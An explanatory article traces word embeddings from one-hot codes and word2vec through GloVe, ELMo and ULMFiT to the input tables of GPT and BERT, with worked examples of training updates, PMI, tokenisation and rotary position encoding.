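# From word vectors to transformer embeddings: what GPT and BERT inherited and what they did not

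## What is a word vector, and what does a transformer do with one?

A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that represents a word. An algorithm learns these numbers from a large body of text, and words used in similar ways end up with similar lists. A program can then measure how close two words are, or pass words to a neural network, which accepts only numbers.

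In the mid-2010s most word vectors were static, meaning that each word had one list of numbers, the same in every sentence. Two well-known programs for making them are word2vec, which a team at Google published in 2013, and GloVe, which came out of Stanford University in 2014. From about 2018 transformers, the type of neural network behind OpenAI's GPT models, Google's BERT and today's chatbots, took over. A transformer also starts by looking up one stored vector for each token, which is a word or a piece of one, but every layer then recomputes that vector using other tokens in the text. The result is a contextual vector, which belongs to one occurrence of a token in one text. The word "bank" therefore gets a different contextual vector in every sentence where it appears, although its static vector never changes.

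Researchers found that similar words had static vectors that were close together, that adding and subtracting these vectors solved some analogies, and that the vectors reproduced social stereotypes from the training text. Later work has tested which of these properties persist inside large transformers. The results are hard to interpret without knowing how training produces each kind of vector. The history of these training methods starts in the 1980s.

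### One-hot codes and distributed representations

The simplest numeric code for a word is its position in a vocabulary list. Neural networks take this position as a one-hot code, a vector as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the word's position and 0 everywhere else. In a vocabulary of five words, "cat" might be (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and "dog" (0, 0, 0, 1, 0).

The usual way to compare two vectors is the dot product, which multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. Dividing the dot product by the product of the vectors' lengths gives their cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Two different one-hot codes never have their 1 in the same place, so their cosine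 similarity is always 0, and "cat" is no more similar to "dog" than to "carburettor".

In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) noted that many language systems of their day still treated words as indices in a vocabulary, with no notion of similarity between them. They thought there were good reasons for this, because such systems are simple and robust, and simple models trained on huge amounts of data had often outperformed complex models trained on less.

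*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes an alternative to local representations such as one-hot codes, which give each entity its own unit. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities. This lets a network generalize automatically. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. With one unit per animal, learning this changes only the chimpanzee unit's connections, so the output for gorillas stays the same. If chimpanzees and gorillas have similar patterns over the same units, changing the connections for one animal also shifts the output for the other.

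A network can learn good patterns by itself, as Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986) showed. The training data described two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all. Each fact consisted of a person, a relationship and a second person, such as Colin, has-aunt, Jennifer. The network received the first person and the relationship as one-hot codes, passed each through its own group of six units, and had to name the second person. Hinton trained it on 100 of the 104 facts and then looked at the six units for the first person. One mainly separated English people from Italians. Another coded the person's generation, and another the branch of the family, though no training fact mentioned generations or branches. None coded the person's sex. Hinton's explanation is that each relationship term already fixes the second person's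 sex, so the first person's sex doesn't help the prediction.

The network got all four facts held back from training right in one run and three in another, but four facts make a very small test. The six units are more interesting because they show that learned coordinates capture the distinctions that help with the training task and leave out the rest. Vectors trained on text behave the same way.

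### The distributional hypothesis

Hinton's network learned from a hand-made list of facts. Nobody has such a list for a whole language, but text is plentiful, and the distributional hypothesis gives a reason to expect text to be enough. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) traces the hypothesis to the linguist Zellig Harris, who in 1954 tied similarity of meaning to similarity of context. The British linguist J. R. Firth made much the same point in 1957, writing that you know a word by the company it keeps. Someone who has never met the word "ouzo" but reads that a waiter poured it into small glasses after dinner can guess that it means something like "brandy". The hypothesis has limits. "Hot" and "cold" appear in nearly the same sentences but mean opposite things. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kennington, 2026) notes that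 people learn what "red" means by experiencing red things, and a corpus holds only sentences about them.

### A language model with a lookup table

*A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) brought these ideas together at a useful scale. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words before it. The standard models of the time, n-grams, counted how often each word followed the previous one or two words. Counting is impractical for longer contexts because, with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, a full table for ten-word sequences needs about 10⁵⁰ entries. Counts also don't capture similarity between words, so an n-gram model trained on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" can't infer that "A dog was running in a room" should be almost as likely.

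Their network computes its prediction as follows. A matrix C holds one row of m numbers for each word in the vocabulary, with m between 30 and 100 in the experiments. For each of the preceding words, the network copies out that word's row. It uses the same matrix at every position, so "cat" has the same vector whether it stands two words back or five. It joins the rows end to end into one long vector x, passes x through a hidden layer, and computes a score for every word in the vocabulary:

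y = b + Wx + U tanh(d + Hx)

Here the vectors b and d and the matrices W, U and H are learned, and tanh squashes each number into the range from −1 to 1. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to 1.

During training on real text, each prediction error leads to a small correction in every matrix involved, including the rows of C that hold the word vectors just used. Words with similar uses need similar corrections, so their vectors move closer together. Because the network's output changes smoothly with its input, training on a sentence about a cat also raises the probability of the matching sentence about a dog.

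A network turns a one-hot code into a dense vector by multiplying the code by a matrix. This copies out a single row of the matrix, as Rong (2014) explains in *word2vec Parameter Learning Explained*. A lookup table is therefore the same as a first layer over one-hot inputs.

Bengio and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among; lower is better. On the Brown corpus, about a million words of varied English, the best n-gram model reached 312. Their neural network reached 276 alone and 252 when they averaged its predictions with those of a three-word n-gram model. On 14 million words of Associated Press news the margin was smaller, with 109 for the mixture and 117 for the best n-gram model. Training was slow, with five passes over the news text taking about three weeks on 40 processors. In that configuration, about 99.7 percent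 of the arithmetic went into the output layer, which has to score all 17,964 words for each prediction.

They also tried filling the table with fixed vectors derived from co-occurrence counts (how often words appear near one another). That failed, and they concluded that learning the vectors and the model jointly was very useful. The matrix C is the direct ancestor of the transformer's input table, which has one learned row per token, is used at every position in the text, and is trained together with the layers above it.

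### word2vec

Ten years later, Mikolov and colleagues dropped the language model and kept the word vectors. They reasoned that, with more efficient ways of computing the output, most of the remaining computation in a network like Bengio's was in its hidden layer, so they removed that layer. The simpler model might represent the data less precisely, but it could train on far more of it. It learned good vectors from 1.6 billion words in less than a day.

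One of the two proposed versions, continuous bag-of-words (CBOW), predicts a word from its neighbours. It looks up the vectors of, say, the four words before and four words after a gap, averages them, and uses the average to predict the missing word. It is called a "bag" because averaging discards word order.

Skip-gram reverses the task and predicts the neighbours from the word. In the sentence "the small cat purrs softly", with a window of two words on each side, the centre word "cat" yields four training pairs, one each with "the", "small", "purrs" and "softly". The model keeps two tables, one with a word vector v for each word, used when it is the centre word, and one with a context vector u, used when it is a neighbour. The score of a pair is the dot product v·u, and in the original form a softmax over all context vectors turns scores into probabilities.

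That softmax needs one dot product for every word in the vocabulary, and vocabularies run from a hundred thousand words to ten million. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, avoided it with negative sampling, which replaces prediction by a series of yes-or-no questions. For each real pair, the program draws k random "noise" words and trains the model to tell the real neighbour from the noise. For one pair, training tries to make this sum as large as possible:

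log σ(v·u) + log σ(−v·u₁) + … + log σ(−v·uₖ)

The vector u belongs to the real neighbour, and u₁ to uₖ belong to the noise words. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The first term rewards a high score for the real pair, and the others reward low scores for the pairs with noise words. Mikolov and colleagues found that 5 to 20 noise words work well on small collections of text and 2 to 5 on large ones.

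Noise words are drawn in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4, so a word a hundred times as common as another is drawn only about 32 times as often. This beat both plain frequency and uniform sampling on every task tested. The program also skips many occurrences of frequent words, because seeing "France" near "Paris" is more informative than seeing it near "the". With the usual setting, it drops about 97 percent of the occurrences of a word that makes up one percent of the text. In one comparison, this skipping cut training time from 38 minutes to 14.

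We can work out a single update by hand with the equations Rong derives. Suppose vectors have only two coordinates. The word vector of "cat" is v = (1, 0), the context vector of its real neighbour "purrs" is (0.5, 0.5), and the context vector of the one noise word, "treaty", is (0.2, −0.4).

- The score for "purrs" is 0.5, and σ(0.5) = 0.62. The target for a real pair is 1, so the model falls short by 0.38.
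- The score for "treaty" is 0.2, and σ(0.2) = 0.55. The target for noise is 0, so the model overshoots by 0.55.
- Each context vector moves along v in proportion to its error. With a step size of 0.1, "purrs" moves toward v, to (0.538, 0.5), and "treaty" moves away from it, to (0.145, −0.4).
- The word vector moves toward the old vector of "purrs" and away from the old vector of "treaty", again in proportion to the errors, and lands at (1.008, 0.041).

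The score for "cat" with "purrs" has risen from 0.50 to 0.56, and its score with "treaty" has fallen from 0.20 to 0.13. Every other row of both tables is unchanged. Training repeats this update for billions of pairs. Real vectors have hundreds of coordinates, and Mikolov and colleagues started from a smaller step size of 0.025.

The word vectors of "cat" and "dog" come to resemble each other because training repeatedly pulls both toward the context vectors of "fur", "vet" and "feed". The objective never compares the two word vectors directly. Rong pictures this as physical strings between each vector and those of its neighbours, tighter for pairs that co-occur more. This is an intuition, and Levy and Goldberg acknowledged in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014) that they knew of no formal proof that the method gives similar words similar vectors. After training,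 most users keep the word vectors and discard the context vectors.

### What the dot product settles at

Levy and Goldberg did prove something about the score v·u itself. Their result uses pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which linguists had used since long before word2vec to measure how strongly two words attract each other:

PMI(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j)) ]

P(i, j) is the share of all word-and-neighbour pairs that consist of i and j, and P(i) and P(j) are the shares in which each word takes part in its role. The product P(i) × P(j) is how often the pair would occur by chance. PMI is therefore 0 when two words meet exactly as often as chance predicts, positive when they meet more often and negative when they meet less. Levy and Goldberg showed that skip-gram with negative sampling reaches its best possible value when, for every pair,

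v·u = PMI(i, j) − log k

An example shows why. Suppose P(i) = 0.001, P(j) = 0.002 and P(i, j) = 0.00002 in a text with a billion pairs. If i and j were independent, they would be expected to occur together 2,000 times. They occur together 20,000 times, ten times as often, so their PMI is the natural logarithm of 10, or 2.30. With k = 5, the program draws five noise words for each of the million pairs in which i is the centre word, and 0.2 percent of those draws, or 10,000, are j. Training therefore includes this pair 20,000 times as real and 10,000 times as noise, so the model's best estimate of the probability that the pair is real is two thirds. The score x with σ(x) = 2/3 is 0.69, which equals 2.30 minus log 5 (1.61).

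For two words that appear together only as often as chance predicts, the same formula gives a score of −1.61. The number of noise words shifts every score by the same amount, and the rest of the formula depends only on co-occurrence statistics. The neural network, though trained by small corrections, is therefore compressing a table of counts, which older counting methods in linguistics already built.

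The result holds under conditions that real training does not meet. The vectors need enough coordinates for each of the billions of dot products to vary independently, and a few hundred per word are too few. Word pairs that never occur have a PMI of minus infinity, which no dot product of finite vectors can equal. The simple formula also assumes that noise words are drawn in proportion to their frequency; raising the frequencies to the 3/4 power changes P(j) accordingly. On 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia with k = 5, Levy and Goldberg found that the objective achieved by trained vectors deviated from its optimum by 39 percent at 100 coordinates, 36 percent at 500 and 7 percent at 1,000.

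Vectors closer to the optimum are not reliably better either. Levy and Goldberg also compressed a version of the PMI table directly, using a standard method from linear algebra. At k = 5 the compressed vectors missed the optimum by about 95 percent, much more than skip-gram's did, yet they matched human judgments of word similarity at least as well. Skip-gram still did better on analogies. Levy and Goldberg suspected this was because its training gives frequent pairs more weight, while the linear-algebra method weights every cell of the table equally.

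*GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) explicitly counts how often each word occurs near each other word, in a single pass through the text. It then fits two tables of vectors, one for words and one for context words, so that the dot product of a word and a context word, plus a constant for each, comes as close as possible to the logarithm of their count. Rare pairs weigh less in the fit because their counts are noisy. The method is motivated by ratios of co-occurrence probabilities. In a corpus of six billion words, "solid" is 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" is about 12 times as likely near "steam" as near "ice". "Water" and "fashion", which do not distinguish the two, have ratios close to 1. Since the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, fitting logarithms makes the difference between the vectors for "ice" and "steam" reflect this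 contrast. The published GloVe vector for a word is the sum of its vectors in the two tables.

Pennington and colleagues reported better scores than word2vec given the same text and training time, but acknowledged that a rigorous comparison was difficult because many settings affect the results. They also argued that counting and predicting methods are not dramatically different at a basic level, since both use the same co-occurrence statistics. Their argument fits Levy and Goldberg's formula well.

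### What a transformer does with its vectors

All these methods produce one vector per word. Hinton had already noted in 1986 that many word forms, such as "bank", are ambiguous, so a program cannot work out meanings one word at a time and has to use the whole phrase or sentence. A transformer does this as part of its ordinary operation.

The text first becomes a sequence of tokens. The model then looks up each token's row in its input table, as Bengio's network did. It also needs position information, because the next operation would otherwise treat the text as unordered. Each token now has its own vector, which is like a running total that the rest of the model adds to.

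Next, a self-attention layer multiplies each token's current vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value vector. To update the token "play" in "the children play", the layer takes the dot product of the query for "play" with the key of every token it may draw on, including "play" itself. A softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to 1. The layer uses these weights to average the value vectors, so if "children" gets a weight of 0.6, its value vector makes up 60 percent of the average. The layer multiplies this average by one more matrix and adds the result to the current vector for "play". A small feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately and adds its result to that vector. Large models repeat this pair of steps dozens of times.

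By the last layer, the vector for "play" includes a good deal of information from neighbouring words, so, as Schüle points out, it differs between "the children play" and "theatrical play". Early transformers could draw on about 512 tokens of text, and by 2024 some could draw on several hundred thousand. Attention compares tokens pair by pair, so the computation grows with the square of the input length.

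To make a prediction, the model takes the dot product of its last vector with every row of an output table, which has one row per token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The original skip-gram model does the same arithmetic, but the vector it multiplies with the output rows is a fixed row from another table, while a transformer produces that vector through a long computation over the text.

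GPT and BERT share these parts and differ mainly in the training task. GPT predicts the next token, and each position can use only itself and the tokens before it. This is Bengio's task with a much longer context. In BERT's training, a special marker replaces some of the tokens in a passage, and the model predicts them from the text on both sides. This is similar to CBOW's task of predicting a word from its neighbours, but CBOW simply averages the neighbours, while BERT uses attention to weigh each one individually and takes their order into account. In both models, the rows of the input table start as random numbers, and training on these tasks adjusts them together with every layer above.

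## How did GPT and BERT come to replace pretrained word vectors?

GPT and BERT start with random numbers in their input tables, whereas the standard practice in the mid-2010s was to start with existing word vectors. Someone building a program to find company names in news stories would download word2vec or GloVe vectors, put them in the first layer of a neural network, and train the rest of the network on labelled examples. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers enlarged the downloaded part until it was nearly the whole network. Pretraining, or earlier training on other data, then covered the word table and the layers above it.

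### Word vectors as a first layer

Using unlabelled text to improve performance on labelled tasks is older than word2vec. Collobert and Weston (2008), in *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing*, trained one network on several tasks together, including tagging parts of speech, finding names and working out who did what to whom. Those tasks needed hand-labelled text, but the network also learned a language model from raw text, which improved the labelled tasks because they shared weights with it. Collobert, Weston and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Language Processing (Almost) from Scratch*, then applied one network design to four tasks, replacing hand-made features with representations learned mostly from unlabelled text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, cite Turian and colleagues (2010) as evidence that pretrained word vectors clearly beat vectors learned from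 scratch.

A later experiment shows roughly how large this advantage was. In *Learned in Translation*, McCann, Bradbury and colleagues (2017) trained the same task networks with different word vectors as input. One task was SQuAD, about 100,000 questions on Wikipedia paragraphs, each answered by a stretch of the paragraph. Its F1 score, out of 100, measures how far the predicted stretch overlaps with the right one. The network scored 65.4 with randomly initialized vectors and 76.0 with GloVe vectors.

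Every layer above the pretrained word vectors still started from random numbers for each new task, so the network had to learn how words combine from that task's labelled examples. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, contrasted this with computer vision, where people usually reused many layers of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, instead of training one from scratch.

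### context2vec and CoVe

*context2vec* (Melamud, Goldberger and Dagan, 2016) modified CBOW, the version of word2vec that predicts a missing word from the average of its neighbours' vectors, by replacing the average with two LSTMs. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one word at a time and updates a running vector at each word, using learned gates to control how much of the old content it keeps. For the gap in "John [ ] a paper", one LSTM reads "John" from the left, and the other reads "paper" and then "a" from the right. A small feed-forward network merges the two results into a single vector for the context.

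Training then uses word2vec's negative sampling on the context vector and the vector of the missing word, "submitted". Levy and Goldberg's result therefore still applies, except that the PMI is now between a word and the rest of its sentence. There are far too many possible sentences to write that PMI table down.

The trained model's closest words for the blank in "This [ ] is due" were "item" and "fact-sheet". When the sentence went on to credit outstanding work and dedication, they became "award" and "prize". Melamud and colleagues also searched for contexts similar to "our work in Uganda and Romania adds a wider perspective". Averaged skip-gram vectors retrieved sentences about Poland, Hungary and Germany in which "add" means "go on to say", while the LSTM vectors retrieved sentences with the right sense of "add". These examples are hand-picked, but the LSTM vectors also did much better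 than averages on three standard tests, including one of choosing the right sense of an ambiguous word. The tests used only cosine similarity between vectors. Melamud and colleagues suggested using the vectors in larger task networks in later work.

McCann and colleagues did this a year later with vectors they called CoVe, for "context vectors". They reasoned that a translation system has to represent each word in its context, so they trained one from English to German and kept only the part that processes the English. This part was a two-layer bidirectional LSTM, and its inputs were GloVe vectors of 300 numbers that stayed fixed during training. For a new task, each word's representation consisted of its GloVe vector followed by the 600 numbers that the LSTM computed for it in that sentence. Both parts were frozen, meaning that training on the task did not change them, and the task network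 above them was still trained from scratch.

On SQuAD, adding these vectors to GloVe raised the score from 76.0 to 79.5, a third of the gain GloVe had made over random vectors. The score was higher with more translation data: an LSTM trained on 30,000 translated image captions gave 76.5, and one trained on 7 million sentence pairs gave the 79.5. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, even the largest data set added only 0.2 points.

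### ELMo

*Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) returned to language modelling, partly because translated sentence pairs are scarce compared with plain text. Its system, ELMo (Embeddings from Language Models), learned from about 30 million English sentences. One two-layer LSTM network predicted each word from the words before it, and another predicted each word from the words after it.

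ELMo's language model built each word's input vector from its spelling instead of looking it up in a table. A small convolutional network slid learned filters along the word's letters and produced a vector of 512 numbers. Every word therefore got an input vector, even one that never appeared in training, whereas word2vec and GloVe have no vector for a word outside their vocabulary. ELMo's input vector for a word was still the same in every sentence, and the LSTM layers then added context.

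For each word the language model thus produced three vectors: h₀ from the spelling, h₁ from the first LSTM layer and h₂ from the second. Each task received a mixture of them:

ELMo = γ (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + s₂h₂)

The weights s₀, s₁ and s₂ are positive and sum to 1, and γ scales the result. The task network learned all four numbers during training, so each task could give more weight to the layers most useful for it. A simple classifier identified parts of speech with 97.3 percent accuracy from the first LSTM layer and 96.8 percent from the second, while the second layer was better for distinguishing word senses, scoring 69.0 against 67.4. The mixture mattered less than the paper's emphasis on deep representations suggests. On SQuAD development data, the network scored 80.8 without ELMo, 84.7 with the top layer alone and 85.2 with the learned mixture.

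Peters and colleagues froze the language model and joined its output, ELMo, to the pretrained word vectors that the task network already used, so ELMo supplemented GloVe rather than replacing it. Adding ELMo raised the score on the SQuAD test set from 81.1 to 85.8 and gave the best published result on all six tasks they tried. It also reduced the need for labelled data. In labelling who did what to whom, a network with ELMo trained on 1 percent of the training set did about as well as one without it trained on 10 percent.

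The word "play" shows how ELMo's vectors differ from static ones. Its nearest neighbours in GloVe are words such as "playing", "game", "players" and "football", nearly all from sport. ELMo's vector for "play" in a sentence about a baseball fielder was closest to that of another "play" in a sports report, and its vector for a Broadway "play" was closest to that of a "play" in a sentence about actors.

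In *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (2018), ELMo's developers tried a transformer in place of the LSTM but still passed the model's internal vectors to a separate task network, so the pretrained model remained a source of features, as GloVe had been.

### ULMFiT

In ULMFiT (Universal Language Model Fine-tuning), Howard and Ruder reused the whole pretrained model for the new task. They first pretrained an ordinary three-layer LSTM language model, including its table of 400-dimensional word vectors, on 103 million words of Wikipedia. Then they continued training it to predict the next word on text from the task, such as film reviews, without using the labels. Finally, they added two small layers on top and trained the whole network to classify. This continued training of a pretrained network is called fine-tuning.

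Others had tried fine-tuning in language processing, with poor results. A network that adapts too fast to a few thousand labelled examples overwrites what it learned in pretraining, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Howard and Ruder gave each layer a step size 2.6 times smaller than that of the layer above, so the lower layers changed more slowly. They also trained only the top layer at first, then added the lower layers one at a time, and they raised the step size briefly before lowering it slowly.

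On IMDb, a set of film reviews to sort into positive and negative, ULMFiT got 4.6 percent wrong, compared with 5.9 percent for the best earlier system and 8.2 percent for CoVe. The comparison with CoVe slightly favours ULMFiT, because McCann and colleagues cut every review off after 200 words. A more telling result is that ULMFiT, with 100 labelled reviews and 50,000 unlabelled ones, matched a network trained from scratch on 100 times as many labelled reviews. With the full training set, pretraining mattered much less, lowering the error on held-out reviews only from 5.63 to 5.00 percent.

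### GPT

OpenAI's first GPT, from June 2018, combined fine-tuning with a transformer. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, describes a model that adds two learned vectors of 768 numbers for each token, one for the token itself and one for its position in the text. The sum then passes through twelve transformer layers. OpenAI pretrained the model on more than 7,000 unpublished books, chosen because they contain long continuous passages, whereas ELMo's training sentences had been shuffled.

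Pretraining makes this sum as large as possible over the whole text:

log P(u₁ | the tokens before it) + log P(u₂ | the tokens before it) + …

Bengio and colleagues had maximized the same kind of sum in 2003, but their network concatenated the rows of the preceding words, so its hidden layer needed separate weights for each position and grew with every word of added context. GPT can use as many as 512 tokens of context because its attention layers apply the same matrices at every position, and the position rows supply the order. Bengio's network also mixed the word vectors only once, in a single hidden layer, while GPT combines information across tokens in twelve successive layers before the prediction.

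For a new task, Radford and colleagues fine-tuned all of GPT's weights and added only a linear output layer and vectors for a few special tokens. They rewrote the task's input as a single sequence of tokens to fit the model. To predict whether one sentence follows from another, for example, they gave GPT the first sentence, a separator and the second sentence, and the new layer classified the pair using the final vector. ELMo had needed a different network on top for each kind of task.

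GPT set new records on 9 of 12 data sets. It scored 86.5 percent on choosing the right ending for a short story, compared with the previous best of 77.6. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks with one overall score, it reached 72.8, compared with the previous best of 68.9. It did worse than an earlier system on one data set, which had only about 2,500 training examples.

GPT's transformer averaged 74.7 on a set of eight tasks with pretraining and 59.9 without it. An LSTM pretrained in the same way averaged 69.1, but it had one layer and GPT had twelve, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of attention. Radford and colleagues also found that transferring only the pretrained input vectors, as people had done with word2vec, improved results. Each transformer layer they transferred improved results further, by up to 9 points in total on one sentence-pair task.

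### BERT

GPT computes its vector for "bank" in "the bank of the river" without using "river". A model that writes text has to work this way, but a program that answers questions about a paragraph can use the whole paragraph. Letting every token attend to both sides would make the training task trivial, because the model could use the word it was supposed to predict.

Devlin and colleagues trained BERT to predict words hidden in a text. They picked 15 percent of the tokens in each passage at random and trained the model to recover them. In a passage of 200 tokens that means 30, of which on average 24 are replaced by a special mask marker, 3 are replaced by a random token, and 3 are left unchanged. The marker never appears in later tasks, so the random and unchanged tokens reduce the mismatch between the training input and the input in those tasks. In a second training task, BERT learned to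 judge whether one stretch of text really followed another. The input vector for each token was the sum of three learned vectors, one for the token, one for its position, and one for the stretch it belonged to.

To fill the gap in "the cat chased a [ ] under the old sofa", CBOW with a window of four words on each side averages the eight static vectors equally. "The" counts as much as "chased", and "the sofa chased a [ ] under the old cat" produces the same average. BERT gives the gap its own vector, and attention can give "cat" and "chased" most of the weight. Position embeddings let BERT distinguish the two sentences. From the second layer on, the neighbours' vectors also reflect their own context, so the vector for "chased" already carries information about who did the chasing. context2vec lies between the two, since it respects word order but combines the left and right sides only once,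 at the end, while BERT uses both sides in every layer.

Devlin and colleagues pretrained BERT on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. For each task, they again added one small output layer and fine-tuned the whole model. The larger of their two models, with 24 layers and 340 million parameters, scored 80.5 on GLUE, against GPT's 72.8. On SQuAD, a single BERT model scored 91.8, slightly better than the best earlier ensemble and the human score of 91.2, and an ensemble of seven BERT models scored 93.2.

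The smaller BERT is the same size as GPT and beat it, but it had learned from about four times as much text. To separate the effect of the extra text from that of seeing the words on both sides, Devlin and colleagues trained a left-to-right version on BERT's data and compared it with a masked version, leaving BERT's second training task out of both. On SQuAD, the left-to-right model scored 77.8 and the masked one 87.9. The gap was much smaller in classifying film reviews, where they scored 92.1 and 92.6 percent. Seeing both sides matters most when a task requires a decision about each word, since a left-to-right model can classify a review after reading all of it.

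### What fell out of use

Fine-tuning replaced frozen features, although frozen features could be almost as accurate. When Devlin and colleagues tested both on finding names in news text, fine-tuning the smaller BERT gave an F1 score of 96.4 on development data. Freezing it and feeding its last four layers to a newly trained two-layer LSTM gave 96.1. They noted that repeated experiments take less computation with frozen vectors, which a program computes only once. Howard and Ruder found a much larger gap on a small question-classification dataset, with 16.1 percent errors when they trained only the last layer and 5.7 percent with their full method. The gaps probably differ because of the network trained on top of the frozen features. Frozen features do well with a capable network, but someone has to design and train that network for each task. Fine-tuning removed this work, and it was quick.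 Anyone starting from the pretrained BERT could reproduce each of its results in at most an hour on one of Google's specialized processors.

Separately trained word tables disappeared along with task-specific networks. Word2vec grew out of a two-stage method by Mikolov and colleagues, in which a simple model learned word vectors and a language model was then trained on top of them. Word2vec kept the first stage and made the resulting vectors available to download. GPT and BERT went back to training the word table and the model together, as Bengio had done.

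In the test on names in news text, the new LSTM scored 91.0 when it received only the vectors from BERT's input table, before any transformer layer had changed them. This was 5.4 points below the fine-tuned model.

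## How does the token embedding layer differ from a word2vec table?

BERT's token embedding layer and a word2vec table are both matrices with one row of learned numbers per entry, and a program looks up rows the same way in both. They differ mainly in what the rows stand for and how training sets their numbers.

### From a sentence to the first layer

The version of BERT that ignores capital letters splits the sentence "I have a new GPU" into "i", "have", "a", "new", "gp" and "u", with a mark on the last piece to show that it continues a word. BERT also adds a classification token at the start and a separator at the end, for a total of eight tokens. GPT-2 splits the same sentence into five tokens because "GPU" has its own row in GPT-2's embedding table.

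The model then looks up each token's row. Suppose a table has only three rows, (0.2, 0.5), (−0.1, 0.7) and (0.4, 0.3). The one-hot code of the second entry is (0, 1, 0), and multiplying it by the table gives

0 × (0.2, 0.5) + 1 × (−0.1, 0.7) + 0 × (0.4, 0.3) = (−0.1, 0.7)

This is the second row. As with word2vec, programs skip the arithmetic and copy the row.

In word2vec, a word's row in the table is its finished vector, whereas BERT and GPT-2 add other vectors to the row before the first layer. GPT-2 has a second table of 1,024 learned rows, one for each position in the text. When "new" is the fourth token, GPT-2 adds the fourth position row to the row for "new". If the row for "new" were (−0.1, 0.7) and the position row (0.1, −0.2), the first layer would receive (0.0, 0.5). BERT has 512 position rows and puts a classification token first, which makes "new" the fifth token. It therefore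 adds the fifth position row, along with the segment vector that marks the first stretch of text. The row for "new" is static, since it depends on neither the neighbouring tokens nor the position, as Luisto notes in *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors* (2025), but the vector that reaches the first layer does depend on position.

Many newer models leave the token's embedding row unchanged and add position information during attention, using rotary position encoding. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as a core component of modern transformers. The model rotates each query and each key by an angle proportional to its position. Suppose the angle is 20 degrees per position, and a query and a key both have length 1 and point the same way, so their dot product is 1. With the query at position 7 and the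 key at position 4, the rotations are 140 and 80 degrees. The two vectors are now 60 degrees apart, so their dot product is 0.5. At positions 107 and 104 it is also 0.5, because only the distance between the tokens matters. Real models split each query and key into many pairs of coordinates and rotate each pair by a different angle per position.

Rotation does not change a vector's length, and the equations in *Translution* (2025) show that it leaves the value vectors unchanged. The first layer of a model that uses this rotation therefore receives the unmodified embedding row for "new", which is the same in every text and at every position, like a word2vec vector.

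### Rows for pieces of words

word2vec builds its vocabulary by listing words. From a billion words of news, Mikolov and colleagues dropped every word that occurred fewer than five times and kept 692,000. They also merged frequent phrases, so that "New York Times" and "Toronto Maple Leafs" each got one vector.

The lack of vectors for unlisted words is a serious problem for a system that has to read and write arbitrary text. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, noted that translation networks typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words. Of the 100 rare words they examined from their German training data, all outside the 50,000 most frequent, 56 were compounds and 21 were names. A translator could translate most of the 100 from their parts.

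"Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units" adapts byte-pair encoding (BPE), a data-compression method from 1994. The vocabulary starts as a list of single characters, and the program repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair into a new entry. In the paper's example code, the text contains "low" 5 times, "lower" twice, "newest" 6 times and "widest" 3 times. The pair "e" and "s" occurs 9 times and no pair is more frequent, so "es" becomes an entry. The next merges produce "est", then "est" with an end-of-word mark, then "lo" and "low". The program can now write "lowest", which never appears in the text, as "low" and "est". The number of merges determines the size of the vocabulary. GPT-2's 50,257 tokens consist of the 256 possible bytes, 50,000 merges and one end-of-text marker.

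BERT uses WordPiece, which Google first developed to segment Japanese and Korean for speech recognition. WordPiece also builds a vocabulary by joining pieces, but according to *Exploring Benefits of Transfer Learning in Neural Machine Translation* (2020), it chooses the pair that most increases the likelihood of the training text under a simple language model. Like PMI, this favours pieces that occur together more often than their separate frequencies predict. In an example from *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), WordPiece splits "Jet makers feud" into "J", "et", "makers", "fe" and "ud".

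Static vectors had also begun to use pieces of words before BERT. *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information* (Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues, 2016) describes the method in fastText, a Facebook program that keeps skip-gram's training but replaces each word's single vector with a sum. The program puts a boundary mark at each end of the word and takes every run of three to six characters. For "where" this gives 14 pieces, and the whole word adds one more, so its vector is the sum of 15 learned vectors. For a word that never appeared in training, the program adds up the vectors of its pieces. To limit memory, it assigns all pieces to 2 million slots, so some unrelated pieces share a vector.

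FastText's word pieces helped most in languages where words take many forms. On Czech grammar analogies, accuracy rose from 52.8 percent with skip-gram to 77.8 percent with fastText. On a standard test of similarity between common English words, fastText did no better than skip-gram, since common words get good vectors without using their spelling.

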